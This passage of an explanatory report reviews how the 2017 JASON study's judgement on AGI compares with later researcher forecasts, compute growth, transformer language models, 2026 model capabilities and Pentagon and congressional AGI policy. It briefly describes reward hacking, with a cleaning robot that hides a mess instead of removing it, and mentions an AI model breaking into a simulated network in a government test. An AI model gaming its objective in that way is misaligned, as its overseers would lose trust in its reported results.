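Such a small change can matter because each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). With enough inputs, this increase can be large even though no single pixel has visibly changed. JASON concluded that a network will always misclassify some inputs, which might be tolerable in a commercial product but probably not in a military one. It recommended that DoD help to turn AI into a proper engineering discipline. Smith's submission for the AAAI was sceptical about superintelligence, but it likewise called research on safer AI urgent and proposed a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering".

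*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, covers some of the same ground as the JASON report. One of its five problems is how to keep a system working when conditions differ from those of its training, and JASON gave a similar warning about unrepresentative training data. Another is "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unwanted way to score well, as when a cleaning robot covers up a mess instead of removing it. Such a robot might be reliable and hard to attack but still have the wrong objective. JASON's "ilities" mostly concern whether a machine does its job dependably, not whether its designers have specified the right job. The other three problems are avoiding harmful side effects, exploring safely, and supervising a system that people cannot constantly watch.

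JASON treated unreliability as an obstacle to using AI in weapons and did not connect it with the existential threats it had dismissed. Others saw a connection. Goodfellow, by then at OpenAI, told the White House that AI systems would eventually need to share their users' values, and that public funding could help researchers start working on this early. Andrew Critch of MIRI complained that machine-learning researchers tended to build something and see what happened, which he thought was the wrong way to approach a superintelligent machine. JASON had noticed the same habit. Its list of deep learning "dogmas" included the belief that when a system works, nobody needs to understand why.

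### The White House view

Another part of the US government had made a similar forecast three months before JASON. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), prepared by a subcommittee with a DoD representative, described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. Its covering letter called broadly human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. This may be closer to Karnofsky's estimate than it sounds, since someone could call a 10% chance "very unlikely", and Karnofsky was forecasting something easier to achieve.

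The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, beginning with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed. But it also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and thought it prudent to give some attention to harmful superintelligence. JASON had much the same view of the timing but recommended no such work. MIRI called the Council's report "very promising", even though the Council did not expect AGI soon and rejected any large policy change on account of superintelligence.

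Unlike JASON, the Council had also asked researchers how the government might recognise that general AI was approaching. The researchers suggested three kinds of milestone: a single system that handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the housework; a single method that replaces several specialised ones; and progress on specific obstacles, especially transferring what a system has learned to new applications. In an interview that MIRI quoted, President Obama also thought it somewhat prudent to look for such benchmarks. He said that if general AI came over three or five decades, a later generation would "be able to see it coming and figure it out".

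Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disputed this in October 2017 in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes it socially acceptable for everyone to leave the building at once, and that nothing short of AGI itself would make it as acceptable to act on AGI. Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge it, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901 when he said powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Yudkowsky thought that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard the problem feels with their current tools, and that it might feel just as hard two years before AGI arrives.

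If he was right, DoD could learn little about how much time it had from JASON's failure to find "present signs" of a revolution in AGI. His argument supports starting safety work before anyone can agree on when AGI will arrive. It gives no reason to think that AGI was close in 2017, since it would apply equally well if AGI were a century away.

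## How has the judgement fared against later forecasts, AI systems and defence policy?

Researchers' forecasts hardly changed in the five years after JASON's report, then became sharply earlier. Grace and colleagues repeated their 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023, each time asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

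| Date of forecast | Who answered | What they forecast | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Machines do every task | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Machines do every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines do every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Researchers in the same survey | Machines do every occupation | 2116 |
| Early 2025 | Volunteers on Metaculus | One system passes four tests | 2031 |

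OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains much of the change. But the team also recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, so part of the change may come from a different mix of people.

Benjamin Todd reported the figure from Metaculus, a forecasting website, in a 2025 review of AGI forecasts for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part and need not be AI researchers. Their target is also different, because a single system has to pass for human in a two-hour conversation, assemble a model car, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. A machine could do all that and still be unable to do many jobs, so the gap between 2031 and 2047 does not reflect optimism alone. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years.

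The researchers surveyed in 2016 also forecast narrower skills, expecting machines to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Chatbots were writing such essays by the end of 2022, while the company Aurora began commercial driverless truck runs in Texas only in 2025. JASON also underestimated progress in language, and it was too optimistic about driving.

### One paragraph on language models

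The JASON report has a single paragraph on how a recurrent neural network, which has a form of memory, learns a language model. The network reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. Its internal state comes to represent everything it has read so far, and programmers can use that state to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. Today's large language models are first trained on much the same task. If a network gives probability p to the word that comes next, its error is −log p, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over an enormous amount of text.

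JASON put this paragraph in a section on coping with small data sets. It thought the lack of large, labelled data sets was "perhaps the biggest obstacle" to applying deep learning to a new problem, and that methods that needed no labels worked only in special cases. But nobody has to label text for next-word prediction, because the text itself contains the right answers. JASON knew the principle, since it pointed out that any data set is a labelled one for an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

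Recurrent networks had a practical drawback, which was that they had to take words in order, so many processors could not easily share the work. In June 2017, five months after JASON's report, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. In a transformer language model, the network calculates three lists of numbers for each word: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then builds a new representation of word i from the values of that word and the words before it:

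outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. A word whose key matches the query well gets a larger weight, however far back it is. During training the network can do these calculations for every word at once, which suits GPUs. JASON's short section on "attention networks" described programs that save computing power by ignoring the empty parts of a picture, which is a different technique.

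JASON had already described the exercise that would make unlabelled text so useful, though its report could not have included a design that nobody had yet published.

### The growth in computing power

JASON estimated that training a network could easily take 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. The first row below is derived from JASON's numbers for a typical GPU cluster, and the figures for later models are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

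| Training run | Operations | Multiple of JASON's upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GPUs for two weeks (2016) | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 300 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500,000 |

Training Grok 4 therefore took about 500,000 times as many operations as JASON's upper figure and 500 million times as many as its lower one. JASON's 16 GPUs, running at full speed, would have needed about 100,000 years to do the same computation. The ratios are probably higher for the largest training runs of late 2026, since Epoch AI found that the computation used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

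JASON had expected chips to improve only slowly, but companies bought far more of them and ran them for longer. JASON had assumed that, in practice, a network could be only as large as a small cluster could train in two weeks, but that limit depended largely on how much anyone was willing to spend.

The spending paid off because networks improved in a fairly regular way as they grew. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's error fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used efficiently in training, so ten times the computation cut the error by about 11%. The formula does not show which abilities a given fall in error will bring.

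JASON's Finding 10, that leading research increasingly needed large organisations, has held up much better. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Smaller groups can still do useful work on models that others have released, but they cannot train a rival to the largest ones.

### From separate domains to general-purpose models

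JASON thought AGI was not near mainly because AI advanced one domain at a time. GPT-3 was an early exception. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic from a few examples in its instructions, without retraining. It often did worse than specialised programs, but one network was doing work that had previously needed several. By 2023 GPT-4 could also answer questions about photographs, the kind of task in JASON's "tip bag" example.

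JASON had also denied that progress in open domains came from creating "elements of general intelligence", such as reasoning and planning. It would be hard to say the same of the models of 2026. On 23 November that year, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast, non-random method for finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect a network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog.

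Eight days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the same model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, but it still had to plan a long series of steps and do original security research. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found.

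GPT-6.2 Astra did two of these different kinds of work, so it is no longer accurate to describe the field as advancing only "in a domain specific manner".

Self-driving cars have taken longer to arrive than JASON suggested in its summary, where it said policy was holding them back more than technology was. Arizona had encouraged companies to test such cars since 2015, yet Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020, and expansion to other cities took years longer. JASON's chapter on military uses was more accurate. It explained that a car must cope with many situations that are each only slightly unusual, such as road markings left over from construction work, snow, careless children and windblown rubbish bins.

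### The dispute over whether this is AGI

Peter Norvig, the only one of JASON's briefers from a company, has since argued that AGI exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that the leading language models already had its most important parts. The models could handle many topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and could learn a new task from instructions. Norvig and Agüera y Arcas compared them to ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable in 1945 but is still recognisable as a general-purpose computer. On this view, breadth makes a system general, even if it makes many mistakes.

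Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), comparing models with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, including reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which a person needs to learn a job over months. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the result shows that a system can excel in some areas and still lack an ability every office worker has.

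*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, fits neither camp neatly. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. The 2026 examples above all have verifiable results, since someone can check whether a proof is valid or whether an intruder got into a network. They are weaker evidence of how well AI could run a department or judge a diplomatic offer.

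The answer therefore depends on which of JASON's meanings of AGI one adopts. A machine able to do "any intellectual task" would have to manage open-ended ones, and it's doubtful that any model does. Another meaning requires a machine to have long-term goals of its own, which GPT-6.2 Astra did not demonstrate when it planned its way through a network, because the testers had told it to. Recent models come closest, at least in software, to meeting the sponsor's original wish for agents that adapt to unfamiliar surroundings.

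### Congress tells DoD to prepare for AGI

By 2025 the committees that oversee DoD were considering AGI. That March Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the department, told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI posed five hard problems for national security. It might produce a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power between countries, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, act with its own agency, or make the world less stable even before it exists. Only the problem of AGI acting with its own agency depends on JASON's picture of machines with their own goals. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, addresses the balance of power and examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence.

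In July 2025 Senator Rounds' bill *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) proposed that DoD set up a committee on AGI. Congress adopted the idea in December under a less specific name. Its annual defence authorisation act (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025) required DoD to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. DoD's Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs are to lead it jointly, and its members include the deputy chiefs of the armed services.

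The committee's first duty is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including any that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan how people could override advanced AI. Congress listed brain-inspired computing and cognitive science among the technologies to watch, alongside the largest current models. JASON had judged some similar approaches not ready to advance quickly.

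Section 1535 requires DoD to plan for AGI, whoever builds it, and provides no money for building it. That is a long way from JASON's view that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to DoD, but it does not directly reverse JASON's advice to keep the research portfolio modest. JASON did not recommend any such planning. Companies paid for the models that revived interest in AGI, so a larger DoD research portfolio might have made little difference to their arrival, though it might have left the department with more people who understood them.

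It is unclear whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June 2026 showing that DoD had established it or held a first meeting. The law does not require the department to announce either. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary of Defense in March to ask for a briefing on the plans. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The committee will close at the end of that year.

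Basumallik and colleagues thought the committee could force DoD to prepare for something it might otherwise neglect. They also saw that it could become a formality, since it has no staff or budget of its own, needs to meet only once every three months, and has busy members who might hand the work to subordinates with less authority. The committee's creation is therefore better evidence of what Congress wants than of what DoD is doing.

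In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed adding an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the next year's act. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have had DoD run war games about AGI, prepare responses to a crisis, and assess the value of a secure, department-led project to develop AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of fields, and did not require them to have goals of their own.

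### What DoD itself has emphasised

DoD's statements have mostly been about using AI quickly. In its January 2026 strategy the department, writing as the Department of War (2026), called the military's adoption of AI "a race" and expected it to redefine military affairs over the next decade. It put less weight on reliability than JASON had, judging that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues).

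Congress moved partway towards JASON's position on this point. Another section of the same act requires DoD to create a common framework for testing AI models, covering their performance, security and documentation. But the framework is not due until June 2027, and DoD has until 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that companies release new frontier models many times a year.

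JASON's preference for AI that helps people has fared well. DoD's flagship AI software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to help commanders follow a battlefield and combine intelligence. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its use surged across the armed forces in 2026.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to the DoD announcement reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that his order defines the new term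 as covering the same technologies as the old one, so the office's new name could easily mislead.

The name change is therefore not evidence that DoD has AGI or anything more advanced. Vincent noted that researchers normally use "artificial superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems that surpass human-level general intelligence. The new name will probably confuse the public, much as JASON feared the phrase "autonomous weapons" would.

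DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of all respondents were serving or had served in DoD. The survey suggests that concern about advanced AI has spread beyond specialists to officials, but it does not test JASON's remark about what most computer scientists believed, because the respondents were officials.

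### Critics of the focus on AGI

Some critics think AGI is the wrong thing for governments to plan around. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability will suddenly transform the economy or the balance of power, because organisations take years to adopt new technology. In August 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had led a national commission on AI and security, and Selina Xu warned in The New York Times that American companies were preoccupied with AGI while China concentrated on spreading existing AI.

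JASON's advice to favour practical uses fits this view well, but the critics, unlike JASON, do not rely on AGI being far away. If the critics are right, DoD gains more from training people to use current models well than from trying to predict the year AGI arrives.

Their argument is a weaker objection to the steering committee than it might seem. Congress told the committee to prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and DoD will have to decide how to test and control those systems whether or not people call them AGI. The RAND testimony also covered dangers, such as help with making weapons, that a model could pose without being able to do every human task.
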